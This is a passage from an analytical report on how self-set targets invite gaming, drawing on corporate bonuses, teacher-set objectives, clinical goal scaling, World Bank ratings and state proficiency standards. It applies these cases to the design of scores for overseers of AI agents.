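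The evidence for Jensen's argument is much weaker than its logic. Jensen concedes that the evidence on costs "is not extensive" and knows of no high-quality estimate for companies as a whole, but still suggests that productivity could rise by 50–100% where the problem exists. This guess relies on Roy's 1952 account of a single machine shop, where Roy worked for almost a year and secretly recorded output. Roy estimated that productivity would rise by 33% to 150% if workers stopped holding back.

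Jensen advised against tying bonuses to budgets, and companies may already have been moving away from the practice. The magazine CFO reported a survey of 237 companies in which the share that tied bonuses to budgets fell from 69% in 1996 to 60% in 2001, still a clear majority.

### Who sets the standard

Murphy's *Executive Compensation* (1999) describes the annual bonus plans of 177 listed US companies. The industrial companies judged most of their accounting measures against a single standard, which was the company's own budget in 54% of cases, the previous year's result in 14%, and a comparison with other companies in only 14%.

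Managers can influence internal standards, such as budgets and past results, more easily than external ones, such as the results of similar companies or the cost of capital. Murphy (2000), in *Performance standards in incentive contracts*, found that companies with internal standards paid steadier bonuses and were more likely to smooth their earnings, which means shifting profit between years to make results look stable.

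One would expect this if managers were shaping both the target and the result. But Murphy also found that companies choose external standards when past performance is a poor guide to current performance. Bonuses may be steadier under internal standards partly because the companies that use them have more predictable businesses.

### Results that land just above the goal

If managers adjust their results to meet a target, unusually many results should land just above it and unusually few just below. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (2016), by Bennett, Bettis, Gopalan and Milbourn, tested this with 5,810 grants of cash, shares or options to the chief executives of 974 large US companies. Each grant depended on an accounting goal such as sales or earnings per share.

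Results bunched just above the target. In repeated random samples of 50, the narrow band just above it held on average 0.45 more results than the band just below. The bunching was clearest for earnings per share. Gopalan (2017), in *Compensation Goals and Firm Performance*, a summary of the final version, reports no bunching at sales goals, perhaps because a sales shortfall is harder to make up than a profit shortfall.

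Companies that just beat their earnings goals also had higher abnormal accruals (accounting entries that raise reported profit without bringing in cash) and lower research and development spending than companies that just missed them. Bennett and colleagues warn against reading these differences as causal. Some executives may simply have worked very hard when they were close to the goal.

Bunching shows that targets influence results, but it isn't evidence that the targets were easy. An executive who negotiated a very low target would usually beat it by a wide margin, unless they held results back. In this sample, the median company's earnings per share were one cent below target, so at least half the companies did not beat that target by a wide margin. Boards seem to have set reasonably demanding financial goals, and the gaming came after those goals were set.

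Some executives probably did hold results back. The bunching was significant only where pay rose more slowly above the target than below it, and targets tended to rise after good results. Chief executives who missed a target were also more likely to lose their jobs, even after Bennett and colleagues controlled for actual performance. Even with linear pay, executives would therefore have a strong reason to care about the target.

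The bunching disappears when the goal depends on other companies. *Get the Money* (2020) examined 1,317 grants whose payout jumped at a goal set relative to a peer group, and found no excess of results on either side of the goal. Executives don't know what their peers have achieved until the period ends, so they can't aim for a narrow win. An employer could similarly score an overseer's agent against other agents on the same jobs and reveal the comparison only afterwards. The employer would need to choose the comparison group, because an overseer could otherwise pick weak agents. Murphy notes that companies often select their own peers.

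### Talking down the forecast

Listed companies can also influence the expectations investors judge them by. Stock market analysts publish forecasts of each company's earnings, and many companies give analysts guidance on what to expect. If a company persuades analysts to lower their forecasts shortly before it reports, an ordinary result can look like good news.

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, examined a pattern in which analysts start out too optimistic and then lower their forecasts to a level the company can beat. The pattern was most pronounced when the company or its executives were net sellers of shares after the earnings announcement, which suggests that some companies were managing expectations to sell at a better price. The link isn't conclusive, since executives may also decide to sell because a good surprise raises the price.

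*The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations* (Bartov, Givoly and Hayn, 2002) found that investors rewarded companies for meeting or beating the latest forecasts. The reward was only somewhat smaller when a company had probably managed its earnings or the forecasts to do so. Investors could have looked up the earlier forecasts, but many apparently gave the latest one too much weight.

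An overseer who can revise an expectation during a job has the same opportunity. If Ines declares 85, sees the agent struggling and changes her figure to 70, she may get a match only because she revised it. The employer can prevent this by scoring her first declaration, though she might then set it lower to be safe. Updated forecasts are still useful for planning, so the employer should collect them but not score them.

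### The case for keeping hard goals

The best argument against dropping targets comes from the goal-setting theory of the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham. It holds that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than with easy goals or an instruction to do their best, provided they accept the goal and are able to reach it. Jensen quotes Locke's tally of more than 500 studies, which took place in at least eight countries and lasted from one minute to 25 years. About 90% had positive results, and one survey found an average improvement of 16% in real organisations.

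Jensen replies that most of these studies couldn't have measured the harm from gaming. Laboratory tasks are usually too short for people to work out how to game them, and nobody else's plans depend on the results. Hard goals are worth having only if the improvement in performance outweighs the harm from gaming. Jensen guesses that it usually doesn't, but admits there is no good statistical evidence either way.

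Neither side's evidence supports paying people when outcomes match their stated expectations. Goal-setting theory favours difficult goals, but a match rate discourages overseers from declaring them. Jensen cites Locke's own advice to motivate people with goals but reward them for performance. The goal-setting studies covered people, so they don't show whether AI agents respond to difficult goals in the same way.

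Some companies try to motivate staff with goals without rewarding them for meeting every goal. Teams at Google set ambitious goals called objectives and key results, and Google advises that a score of 60–70% is about right. Someone who always scores 100% is probably setting goals that are too easy, so under this system a perfect match rate would suggest that an overseer's expectations were too easy. Google also advises teams not to treat the scores as performance evaluations.

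It is unclear whether very ambitious goals work better than ordinary targets. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) gave people either moderate or very ambitious goals for running a simulated company. The ambitious goals helped a few people do very well, but many others abandoned them, and performance did not improve overall. An employer who can tolerate many failures for an occasional big success might still prefer ambitious goals.

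Jensen describes a chief executive who demanded much harder targets while still paying bonuses for meeting the budget. Managers spent much of the first year lobbying for smaller targets, then gave up when they realised they would miss them. They hid the shortfall until the last minute, and the chief executive lost his job. The story is a good reason not to tie pay to meeting very ambitious targets, but it offers little evidence about ambitious goals kept separate from pay.

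Some people lie about their performance against a goal even when no pay depends on it. In an experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma that Jensen reports, people who had come close to a goal lied about their performance 48% of the time when they were paid for reaching it and 34.8% of the time when they weren't. People told only to do their best lied 14.8% of the time in similar circumstances.

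### What a high rate of met targets can show

Companies sometimes choose easy targets openly. Merchant and Manzoni (1989) studied 54 business units in 12 corporations for *The achievability of budget targets in profit centers* and found that most had budgets they could expect to meet eight or nine years out of ten. Many textbooks recommended targets that managers would meet less than half the time. The managers said their budgets were still challenging, and that reliable figures helped with planning, reporting and control. A match rate of 85% would be normal in these companies and would not be evidence of sandbagging, because the people approving the budgets wanted figures they could count on.

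Comparing types of target is more informative. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance*, examined the annual bonus plans of S&P 500 companies, which often include environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. Of the 247 companies whose ESG results they could classify, 76% met or exceeded every ESG target and 2% missed them all. Of 479 companies, 44% met or exceeded every financial target and 22% missed them all.

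Outsiders usually find it harder to judge the difficulty of an ESG target than that of a financial one. If the companies had met hard ESG targets, their ESG ratings should have been high beforehand or risen afterwards. Badawi and Bartlett found no significant link between meeting the targets and past or later scores from three rating agencies, though they accept that the scores may be poor measures. Companies that met all their ESG targets also received more shareholder votes against their executives' pay, while those that met all their financial targets did not. However, the usual measures of weak governance and entrenched chief executives had no meaningful link with meeting ESG targets.

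Among the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, more than a third missed one on worker safety, usually an injury rate that they also had to report to a government agency. This fits the idea that managers find it harder to set easy targets on measures that outsiders can check. But safety targets may be common in dangerous industries such as energy, where more companies missed ESG targets.

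A more direct test compares each target with the previous result. *Difficulty of Sustainability Performance Targets in CEO Bonus Plans* (Lenihan and Brennan, 2023) makes this comparison for S&P 500 companies in 2014. On average, sustainability targets were 14.6% easier than the previous year's performance, and financial targets were 9.2% harder. Lenihan and Brennan conclude that boards set easy sustainability targets.

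That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only 48 of the 211 sustainability targets could be compared with the previous year's results, and one of those was 356% easier than the previous result. Without it, the targets were on average about 7% easier, rather than 14.6%. The median sustainability target equaled the previous year's result, which is lenient because it required no improvement, but it was not below what the company had already achieved. The median financial target was only 1.4% above the previous year's result.

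Previous results can also mislead if last year was unusually good or conditions have changed, so an outside forecast helps. Lenihan and Brennan describe a study by Kim and Yang of S&P 500 bonus plans, which found that targets for growth in earnings per share were lower than both past growth and analysts' forecasts. In Britain, Abernethy and colleagues found that the earnings targets attached to share options were slightly above expected performance, but that more powerful chief executives had easier ones. This is useful evidence because it links easy targets to the ability to negotiate them. However, a forecast is a weak yardstick if the company has persuaded analysts to lower it.

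An employer can test this better than any of these researchers could, by telling Ines before a random half of her jobs that the match won't count towards her score. If she declares higher targets on those jobs and her agent does no better on them, the score has been lowering her targets. If her targets are the same on both halves, she may be cautious or badly informed, but she probably isn't lowering them to improve her match rate. She could still hide that by declaring low targets on every job, so the employer would also need forecasts from someone who gains nothing from her score.

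## Field records: teachers, clinicians and project staff scored on goals they set

A statistical model can provide a forecast that isn't influenced by anyone's stake in the score. Atteberry and LaCour (2021) made such forecasts in *Making a Tough Choice* for pupils in seven American schools where teachers set the targets and earned bonuses when pupils met them. Clinicians who use goal attainment scaling and World Bank project staff are also judged on goals they set, but it is harder to tell how demanding those goals are.

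### Teachers who set a target for every pupil

American schools call these targets student learning objectives. By 2015 about 30 states recommended or required them. Federal programmes had pushed states to include pupils' progress in teacher evaluations, but the usual statistical measure needs state test scores, which exist for only 20% to 30% of a district's teachers. Targets that teachers set can cover the rest.

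Atteberry and LaCour studied an unnamed district that ran its scheme from 2011–12 to 2014–15 in schools with low scores and many poor pupils. Each autumn, teachers looked at every pupil's results from the previous spring and committed to a target score for the following spring. They set targets in maths and English for both the state test and MAP, a test that schools use mainly to guide teaching. The records for grades 4 to 8 contain about 34,000 targets.

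A teacher earned no bonus if fewer than half of their pupils met their targets. Otherwise the bonus was $5,000 multiplied by the share of pupils who met them, so 50% paid $2,500 and 80% paid $4,000. The average salary was about $49,500. Above the threshold, the bonus was proportional to the match rate, and a teacher could have earned nearly all of the $5,000 by setting very low target scores.

The table shows the percentage of targets that pupils met.

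| Test | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State test, English | 50 | 32 | 45 | 45 | 43 |
| State test, maths | 38 | 63 | 76 | 67 | 61 |
| MAP, English | 60 | 61 | 57 | 62 | 60 |
| MAP, maths | 67 | 64 | 61 | 68 | 65 |

Overall, pupils met about 57% of the targets. If a teacher honestly sets targets at the middle of the range of likely scores, pupils should meet about half of them, so this rate is much closer to honest forecasting than to systematically and deliberately setting low targets.

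Atteberry and LaCour also compared the targets with a model's predictions of each pupil's spring score, based on earlier scores and background, and this comparison supports the same conclusion. On three of the tests, the median target was close to the prediction. On the state English test, it was 0.27 standard deviations higher (on a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average). Individual targets varied a lot, though, and some were more than one standard deviation above or below the prediction.

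### Why teachers didn't set easier targets

Poor forecasting may help explain why pupils missed so many targets, but not why teachers left themselves so little margin, since it takes no skill to set a target that almost any child would reach. The teachers had no formal training in setting targets, and even targets below the model's prediction often proved too high. On the MAP English test, the gap between target and score had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a teacher who wanted to be 90% sure of a match would need to aim about one standard deviation below the expected score. The average target was only 0.09 to 0.15 below the average result.

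The 50% threshold should have made teachers more cautious in setting targets, since one pupil missing a target could cost a teacher $2,500. Above the threshold, each additional 10 percentage points was worth $500, so teachers could earn more by making targets easier until every pupil met them. A teacher who expected 70% of pupils to meet honest targets would still clear the threshold, but would earn $1,500 less than with targets every pupil could meet.

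Principals reviewed the targets, which probably reduced slack. In laboratory experiments, slack fell by about half when managers could reject a budget. But at one elementary school, under the same principal, pupils met 37% of their state English targets and 84% of their MAP maths targets. At all five elementary schools, pupils missed more targets on the state test than on MAP in both subjects. The state used its own test to hold schools to account, so principals may have insisted on higher targets there. Testing this guess would require a record of the targets they sent back.

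The remaining explanation is professional norms, since a teacher may not want to put in writing that they expect very little of a child. On the state maths test, teachers who met at least 80% of their targets in the first year had set them about half a standard deviation below the model's prediction. The next year they set less lenient targets, and the share that pupils met fell from nearly all to 76%. Teachers who met fewer than half of their targets in the first year had set them 0.60 standard deviations above the prediction, and their pupils met only 18%. The next year they lowered their targets, and pupils met 58%.

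Atteberry and LaCour point out that the successful teachers raised their targets despite a financial reason not to. This is decent evidence of restraint, but a group selected for extreme results one year usually looks less extreme the next, even if nobody changes their approach. The records also don't show what the teachers were thinking.

The state maths results are the best evidence of a move towards easier targets. Between the first and second years, the average target fell by 0.58 standard deviations, while pupils' scores barely changed. Some reduction made sense because the first year's targets had been too high, but teachers overcorrected. In each of the next three years, the average target was 0.30 to 0.52 standard deviations below the average result. A change in the difficulty of the state test could also produce such shifts, because teachers worked from the previous spring's scores.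 State English targets rose in the second year, and MAP targets showed no clear trend, so targets did not generally become easier over the four years of bonuses.

### Whether higher targets raised scores

Pupils with higher targets scored higher, even when Atteberry and LaCour compared pupils with similar earlier scores and backgrounds. A target one standard deviation higher was associated with a spring score 0.17 to 0.47 standard deviations higher, depending on the test. This could mean that high expectations encourage pupils or their teachers to work harder, or that teachers notice things the comparison doesn't account for, such as a child who has started to enjoy maths.

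To separate these explanations, Atteberry and LaCour compared the same pupil across different years, and the association shrank to between 0.04 and 0.13. They also compared the same pupil's targets on different tests in the same year and found an association of 0.22. This second comparison rules out explanations such as a hard year at home, but not the possibility that a child is better at maths than English and the teacher knows it.

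Even if the whole 0.22 were an effect of the target, teachers would still have an incentive to set low targets. Raising a target by one standard deviation would raise the pupil's score by only about a fifth of that, so the pupil would be less likely to meet it. Higher targets could therefore help pupils while reducing their teacher's bonus.

Match rates may disadvantage more effective teachers the most. Atteberry and LaCour estimated each teacher's effectiveness from pupils' progress in the previous year. Teachers with higher estimates tended to set more ambitious targets (correlations of 0.21 to 0.50), but their targets were not more accurate. A match rate would therefore probably understate how much better these teachers are.

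Evidence from other districts also casts doubt on the match rate as a measure of teaching. In *What We Have Learned From Early Studies* (2015), Lachlan-Haché reviewed nearly 20 studies of student learning objectives and found only an inconsistent link between meeting them and pupils' gains on state tests. Many of the studies were internal evaluations, and some omitted basic details such as sample sizes. In Denver, the share of objectives that earned one of the top two marks for quality rose from 25% to 72% in four years, while training also improved, but a well-written objective can still be easy. Austin reviewed every objective at the start of the year and audited a random sample of results at the end, so someone other than the teacher could at least challenge them.

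### Goal attainment scaling and its built-in check

Goal attainment scaling, a scoring method used by clinicians, includes a check for easy goals. Kiresuk and Sherman introduced it in 1968 to evaluate community mental health programmes, and rehabilitation teams now use it too. Before treatment, the clinician chooses a few goals, often with the patient, and describes five possible results for each. The expected result scores 0, better results score +1 or +2, and worse ones score −1 or −2.

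Suppose a physiotherapist, Maya, is treating a man who has had a stroke. She expects him to walk 50 metres with a stick after twelve weeks, so that result scores 0. Walking 100 metres would score +1, 200 metres +2, 20 metres −1, and anything less −2. She writes similar scales for getting dressed and preparing a meal. Twelve weeks later, he can walk 100 metres and does the other two tasks as well as she expected.

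The usual formula combines the goals into one number, called a T-score:

T = 50 + 10 × Σ(*wx*) ÷ √(0.7 × Σ*w*² + 0.3 × (Σ*w*)²)

Here *x* is the result on each goal, *w* is the goal's weight, and Σ means the sum over all goals. The formula assumes a correlation of 0.3 between goals, because a patient who does well on one tends to do well on the others. Scores are meant to average 50 across patients, with a standard deviation of 10. With three equally weighted goals, the bottom of the fraction is about 2.19. Maya's patient scores +1, 0 and 0, so his T-score is 54.6.

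If Maya had set each goal one level lower, with 20 metres as the expected walk, the same recovery would have scored +2, +1 and +1. His T-score would have been 68.3, although he met all three goals either way. Setting easier goals stops raising a match rate once success is certain, but it keeps raising a T-score until every goal reaches +2.

The check uses a team's average score over many patients. If the team forecasts well, results above and below expectation should roughly cancel out, leaving a mean T-score near 50. In a 2009 guide to the method, Turner-Stokes explains that if a team tries to inflate its results by setting cautious goals, its mean will be above 50, while an overambitious team's will be below 50.

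Good treatment can also push the mean above 50, but only if it works better than the clinicians expected. Suppose Maya's team adopts a new exercise programme that doubles the distance its patients can walk. The team's scores will rise at first. Once the team has seen these results, it should set 100 metres as the expected result, and the mean should return to about 50. A high mean for a few months may therefore reflect better treatment, but if it persists for years, cautious goals are the more likely explanation.

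By the same reasoning, a mediocre team that correctly expects mediocre results will also average about 50. The mean helps check how a team sets goals, but it can't show which team provides better care. A team could also defeat the check by mixing easy goals with hopeless ones. If two-thirds of its equally weighted goals end at +1 and one-third at −2, the results average zero.

Observed mean T-scores can be close to 50. In an international study of botulinum toxin for stiff arm muscles after a stroke, Turner-Stokes and colleagues (2013) followed 456 adults. Their mean T-score rose by 17.6 points to a little above 50, and about 80% of them achieved their main goal. An 80% match rate can be consistent with honest goals, because the expected result counts as a success. If 40% of results are at 0, 20% at each of +1 and −1, and 10% at each of +2 and −2, patients meet 70% of their goals even though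 none were set too low. An employer who uses a five-level scale should therefore not assume that honest goals produce a 50% match rate.

In Kiresuk and Sherman's original design, staff set a patient's goals at intake, before the patient was randomly assigned to a treatment. This was a better safeguard than the average, because easy goals were equally likely in every group and so couldn't systematically favour one treatment. An employer could similarly have Ines write the expectations for a batch of jobs, then assign each job at random to her agent or Karl's. Lenient expectations would raise both agents' match rates, but with a large enough batch the employer could still tell which agent did better.

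### World Bank projects and their own objectives

Each World Bank project has a stated objective, with indicators and targets. When the project closes, its staff write an evaluation. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviews that evaluation and gives a final rating on a six-point scale. The rating reflects whether the objectives were relevant and whether the project achieved them efficiently. The usual headline figure is the share of projects rated "moderately satisfactory" or better.

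According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021* (2021), this share rose from 79% for projects that closed in fiscal year 2019 to 88% for those that closed in fiscal year 2020. The share with one of the top two ratings rose more, from 34% to 51%.

The 2020 figure fell as the Independent Evaluation Group reviewed more projects, from 88% of 194 projects to about 83% of 248 in its *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024). If the first 194 ratings stayed the same, only about 65% of the 54 additional projects reached the mark. Projects that are evaluated quickly tend to get better ratings, so the newest figure in any edition is probably too high.

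In the 2024 edition, the share was 68% for fiscal year 2013 and 84% for fiscal year 2023, with almost no change after 2020. This is the newest finished edition found in searches for this topic, though by August 2025 the group had a plan for the next one. The rise over the decade still needs explaining, even after the correction for 2020.

Lower ambition is one possible explanation. The Independent Evaluation Group cites a warning from Bulman, Kolkma and Kraay (2015) that some of the variation in ratings may reflect how ambitious or attainable the objectives were rather than what the projects achieved. A project that connects 12,000 homes to the electricity grid against a target of 10,000 can get a better rating than one that connects 60,000 against a target of 100,000.

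### Testing whether ambition fell

The evaluators first looked for simpler explanations of the 2020 jump. Ratings rose in almost every type of project, so a change in the mix of projects could not account for it. Reviewers did not seem more lenient either, since their ratings differed from the staff's own in 15% of cases, compared with 18% the year before. But even strict reviewers cannot correct for easy targets if they accept the targets the project set.

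To test whether staff were avoiding risk, the evaluators compared education and transport projects with earlier projects in the same country. In education, 82% of the follow-up projects with many new and difficult activities did at least as well as their predecessors, compared with 64% of those that mostly repeated the earlier design. Transport results were similar. The Independent Evaluation Group concluded that high ratings "do not appear to signal risk aversion".

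That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The education percentages imply only about 11 highly novel projects and 14 repetitive ones. Staff also mostly added difficult activities where the earlier project had gone well, so the novel projects probably had better prospects from the start. A novel project can also be unambitious, for example if it adds a teacher certification system with a very low target.

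In a more direct test, the Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2020* (2020) sorted the objectives of 989 projects into four levels, from simple outputs to nationwide changes in well-being. Most investment projects aimed for level 2, which includes better access to public services. Of these, 77% were at least moderately satisfactory, compared with 73% of those that aimed for level 3, such as higher farm incomes. Across all types of lending, each extra level was associated with a score about 0.10 lower on a four-point scale for achieving objectives. This difference halved and was no longer statistically significant once the evaluators accounted for the type of loan.

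They then used machine learning to classify the objectives of 3,119 projects rated since 2009. About three-quarters of the investment projects were at level 2 and a quarter at level 3, with little change over the years. This is the best evidence against a general decline in ambition, but it covers only the kind of objective, not the size of the target. "Better access to electricity" is a level 2 objective whether the target is 10,000 homes or a million. The classification also ignores context, even though the same result can be routine in one country and a major achievement in another.

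The 2021 evaluators examined targets for 340 indicators from 79 projects at the two extremes of the ratings. Projects whose objectives all had the highest achievement rating met or exceeded 97% of their targets. Projects with only low ratings still met or exceeded 47%. The evaluators list several reasons a project could meet a target but get a low rating, including weak evidence, an indicator that doesn't measure the objective, and targets that were "intentionally overly conservative". They don't say how common deliberately easy targets were.

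They also found that when a project fully achieved its original numerical target, the result matched the target exactly in 27% of cases. They considered this implausible and questioned the data. Some exact matches are natural, since a project with money for 40 clinics may well build 40. Others could occur because staff stopped at the target or adjusted the figures.

Better measurement might explain part of the long rise in ratings. The share of projects with good monitoring and evaluation rose from 25% in fiscal year 2010 to 59% in fiscal year 2020, and good monitoring can help staff correct problems early. But among objectives to strengthen institutions, those that relied on anecdotes or counts of completed activities averaged 2.6 out of 4 for achievement, almost as high as the 2.7 average for those with direct measures of success.

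The Independent Evaluation Group acknowledges that its reviewers and the Bank's managers seldom examined whether targets were appropriate, and that its method did not require reviewers to do so. Its tests make a large shift to simpler kinds of project unlikely, but they can't rule out lower numerical targets, because nobody compared the targets with an independent forecast of what each project would achieve.

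Two other parts of the World Bank Group provide a partial comparison. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) invests in private companies, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures foreign investments. According to the plan for the Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2025* (2025), ratings of their investment and guarantee projects also use market or industry benchmarks, which staff can't set for themselves. IFC's ratings didn't rise in the decade before 2019, while the Bank's did, which fits the idea that self-set targets inflate ratings. But MIGA's ratings rose steadily for ten years, and the three institutions do different work, so the comparison is weak evidence.

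### Money and control over the measure

The teachers had the clearest financial reason of the three groups to set easy goals, but their match rate was the lowest, at about 57%. About 80% of patients in the botulinum toxin study achieved their main goal, and 84% of recent World Bank projects were rated at least moderately satisfactory. These figures are not strictly comparable, since a moderately satisfactory project may have missed some of its targets. Still, the teachers' record shows that paying people for matches doesn't always produce a high match rate.

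Control over the measure may matter more. The teachers could choose only a number, on a standard test the district had selected, and a principal could compare that number with last year's score. A clinician describes the possible results in words, and World Bank staff choose the indicator as well as the target. An outsider would have more trouble spotting an easy goal in these two cases. This fits the record of companies that met more of their environmental and social targets than their financial ones. A better study would compare teachers who use standard tests with teachers who write their own, under the same bonus. Records from schemes like Indiana's pilot, which barred teachers from using standardised tests for their objectives, would be a good place to start.

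An employer with enough records of an agent's past jobs could copy Atteberry and LaCour's method. A simple model would predict the result of each new job, and the employer would compare the prediction with Ines's target. A gap on one job proves nothing, because she may have information that the model lacks. If she regularly declares 15 checks fewer than the model predicts and the results are close to her figures, she probably predicts the agent's work better than the model does. If the results are closer to the model's predictions, she is either too pessimistic or leaving slack. The method will be least reliable for new agents and unfamiliar jobs, where the employer has few records and most needs an honest expectation.

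## Education records: state proficiency standards and university grades

An employer with too few records to predict an agent's results can still compare overseers' standards by giving their agents a common test. U.S. federal statisticians have compared states' proficiency standards in a similar way since 2003. Universities also have trouble with lenient standards but rarely have a common test, and Harvard has decided to limit the number of top grades instead.

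### How states could define "proficient"

The No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 federal law, required states to test pupils in reading and maths every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school. It aimed to make every pupil "proficient" by the end of the 2013–14 school year. But each state could choose its own tests and pass marks, as the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, explains in *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2007).

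A state's proficiency rate is much like a match rate. The state sets the standard pupils must meet, and the rate is the share who meet it. A state can raise its rate by teaching pupils better or by lowering the pass mark, and the rate alone doesn't show which happened.

NCES compares pass marks using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test taken by a sample of pupils in every state. States don't control its content or its levels. "NAEP Basic" means partial mastery of the skills a pupil needs, and "NAEP Proficient" means competence in challenging material. In grade 4 reading, these levels start at 208 and 238 on a scale from 0 to 500.

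NCES starts with the share of pupils who met the state's standard in the schools that took part in NAEP. It then estimates the spread of NAEP scores in the same schools and looks for the score, *e*, at which the two shares are equal:

share of pupils scoring at least *e* on NAEP = share of pupils who met the state's standard

In *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, Yee and Cramer (2026) give the example of a state where 70% of pupils meet the standard. If the top 70% of its pupils score 241 or more on NAEP, the state's standard is equivalent to 241. If another state also passes 70% of its pupils but its top 70% score only 215 or more, its standard is 26 points easier.

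An employer could do the same with lists of written criteria, because the method needs only a pass rate and some results on a common test. Suppose Ines and Karl both have a 90% match rate on their own jobs. The employer runs their agents on a common set of jobs and finds that Ines's agent scores at least 64 on 90% of them, while Karl's scores at least 44 on 90%. Karl's expectations are then about 20 points easier, even if nobody can tell from reading his criteria.

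The method gives an answer even when the two tests have nothing in common, so the answer can be meaningless. "You can map anything onto NAEP," the education researcher Andrew Ho said in *NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar* (Viadero, 2009). NCES therefore checks whether the mapping reproduces the pass rates of individual schools. If mapping error accounts for more than half of the variation between schools, NCES warns readers not to rely on that state's result without other evidence.

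### Whether states lowered the bar

*Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009) found that the standards of the five strictest and five most lenient states in 2007 were 29 to 30 points apart on the NAEP scale, where one standard deviation in pupils' scores was about 35 points. The difficulty of the standards explained about 70% of the variation in states' proficiency rates, so a ranking of states by proficiency rate mostly reflected how easy their tests were to pass.

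Bandeira de Mello and colleagues also compared each state's standards for 2005 and 2007. They separated states that had substantially changed their tests from states that considered their results comparable across the two years. The table counts statistically significant changes, so a state can appear up to four times.

| Grade and subject | Changed tests: looser | Changed tests: tighter | Comparable tests: looser | Comparable tests: tighter |
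|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Grade 8 reading | 7 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Grade 4 maths | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Grade 8 maths | 9 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 12 | 21 | 11 |

The news coverage focused on the states that had changed their tests, where standards appeared to loosen in 26 instances and tighten in 12, with no clear change in another 20. Mark Schneider, who ran NCES until 2008, told Viadero that many states were clearly changing their standards as 2014 approached so that more pupils would count as proficient.

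The states with comparable tests make this explanation less convincing. They had less opportunity to adopt an easier standard, but loosening outnumbered tightening by about two to one there as well. Ho thought that most states hadn't changed their pass marks and that scores were rising faster on state tests than on NAEP. If schools concentrate on what the state test covers, more pupils will pass it while their NAEP scores stay the same. The state's standard will then look easier on the NAEP scale, even though nobody has lowered it.

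Officials in some states gave local explanations for the changes in their standards. In Wyoming, standards fell in both subjects and both grades, by almost 35 points in grade 4 maths. An official there said that the old test had measured schools against a high standard, with no consequences for those that fell short. Panels of teachers had helped design the new test around what pupils in each grade should be able to do. That is a reasonable way to set a standard, but Wyoming may also have been happy with a high standard only while nothing depended on it. In Montana, standards rose without any deliberate decision, and officials guessed that testing more grades and training more teachers had contributed.

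States did not lower their standards faster as the deadline approached, as they should have if the deadline was driving them to do so. NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2011) found that states that changed their tests between 2007 and 2009 tightened their standards in 21 cases and loosened them in only 5. Over the whole period from 2005 to 2009, though, loosening was more common than tightening, by 40 cases to 25. An earlier comparison, Education Next's *Keeping an Eye on State Standards*, found that standards fell in five states between 2003 and 2005 and rose significantly in others, including Montana and Texas.

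Some states probably lowered their standards to look better, but these records don't show a general race to lower them. Similarly, most teachers who earned bonuses for meeting targets they had set for their pupils took much less advantage of the scheme than they could have.

### Why standards later rose

In 2009, 35 of 50 states had a grade 4 reading standard below NAEP Basic. Yee and Cramer followed the 48 states with data for 2013, 2019 and 2022 and found that the number with a standard below NAEP Basic fell from 26 to 1, then rose to 2. Most states now set "proficient" at about the level NAEP calls Basic.

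Peggy Carr of NCES told K-12 Dive, an education news site, that states raised their standards because they saw how they compared with other states. This would be encouraging for an employer, since publishing a comparison takes little effort. Publication may have helped, but it didn't work quickly. NCES had published state-by-state comparisons since 2007, and six years later more than half of the 48 states still set their grade 4 reading standards below NAEP Basic.

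Shared tests may also have helped to raise state standards. By 2009, 48 states had joined an effort to write common academic standards, and the federal government was preparing $350 million in grants for common tests. A state that shares a test with others can't easily lower the pass mark by itself. In 2017, states in one of the two main testing groups had standards closer to the NAEP Proficient level than many other states did. By 2022, however, about 40 states were running their own tests again or had never stopped, and nearly all of them had grade 4 reading standards at the NAEP Basic level or higher. This suggests that states didn't need shared tests to keep their standards up.

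The pressure on states had also eased. The 2014 deadline passed, and Congress replaced the law in 2015, so a state no longer had to promise that every pupil would be proficient. The timing fits the large rise in standards between 2013 and 2019, but not the tightening between 2007 and 2009. The three changes overlapped, and the mapping studies can't separate their effects, so an employer who copied only one of them might not get the same result.

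A state standard below NAEP's doesn't prove that the state is lenient. James Harvey, who led a group of school superintendents, called NAEP's Proficient level "unrealistically high". His group calculated that in most other countries, fewer than half of fourth-graders would reach it in reading. NCES says that states needn't copy NAEP's levels. An external standard can show that Karl's expectations are easier than Ines's, but not which of them is right.

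### Recent changes to pass marks

Yee and Cramer's is the latest full study of state proficiency standards, although its data are from 2022. In grade 4 reading, the gap between the strictest and most lenient states narrowed from 76 points in 2013 to 38 in 2019, then widened to 49 in 2022.

Since then, several states have lowered their pass marks. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* describes three cases. New York lowered its pass mark in 2023 and reported improvements across the board in 2024, but its proficiency rates fell on half the NAEP tests. Wisconsin also reported higher rates after lowering its pass marks, but most of its NAEP scores declined. Oklahoma's NAEP proficiency rates fell in reading and rose slightly in maths between 2022 and 2024.

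Oklahoma provides the clearest evidence, because its own officials had worked out what the 2024 results would have been under the old standard. According to *State's Academic Progress Stagnant*, a local news report, internal documents showed that they would have been similar to the previous year's. The state published the higher figures from the new scoring without explaining the change. It may have had good reasons to lower the standard, since it had raised its expectations in 2017 to bring them closer to NAEP's. But parents who saw only the new rates would have thought that schools had improved a lot.

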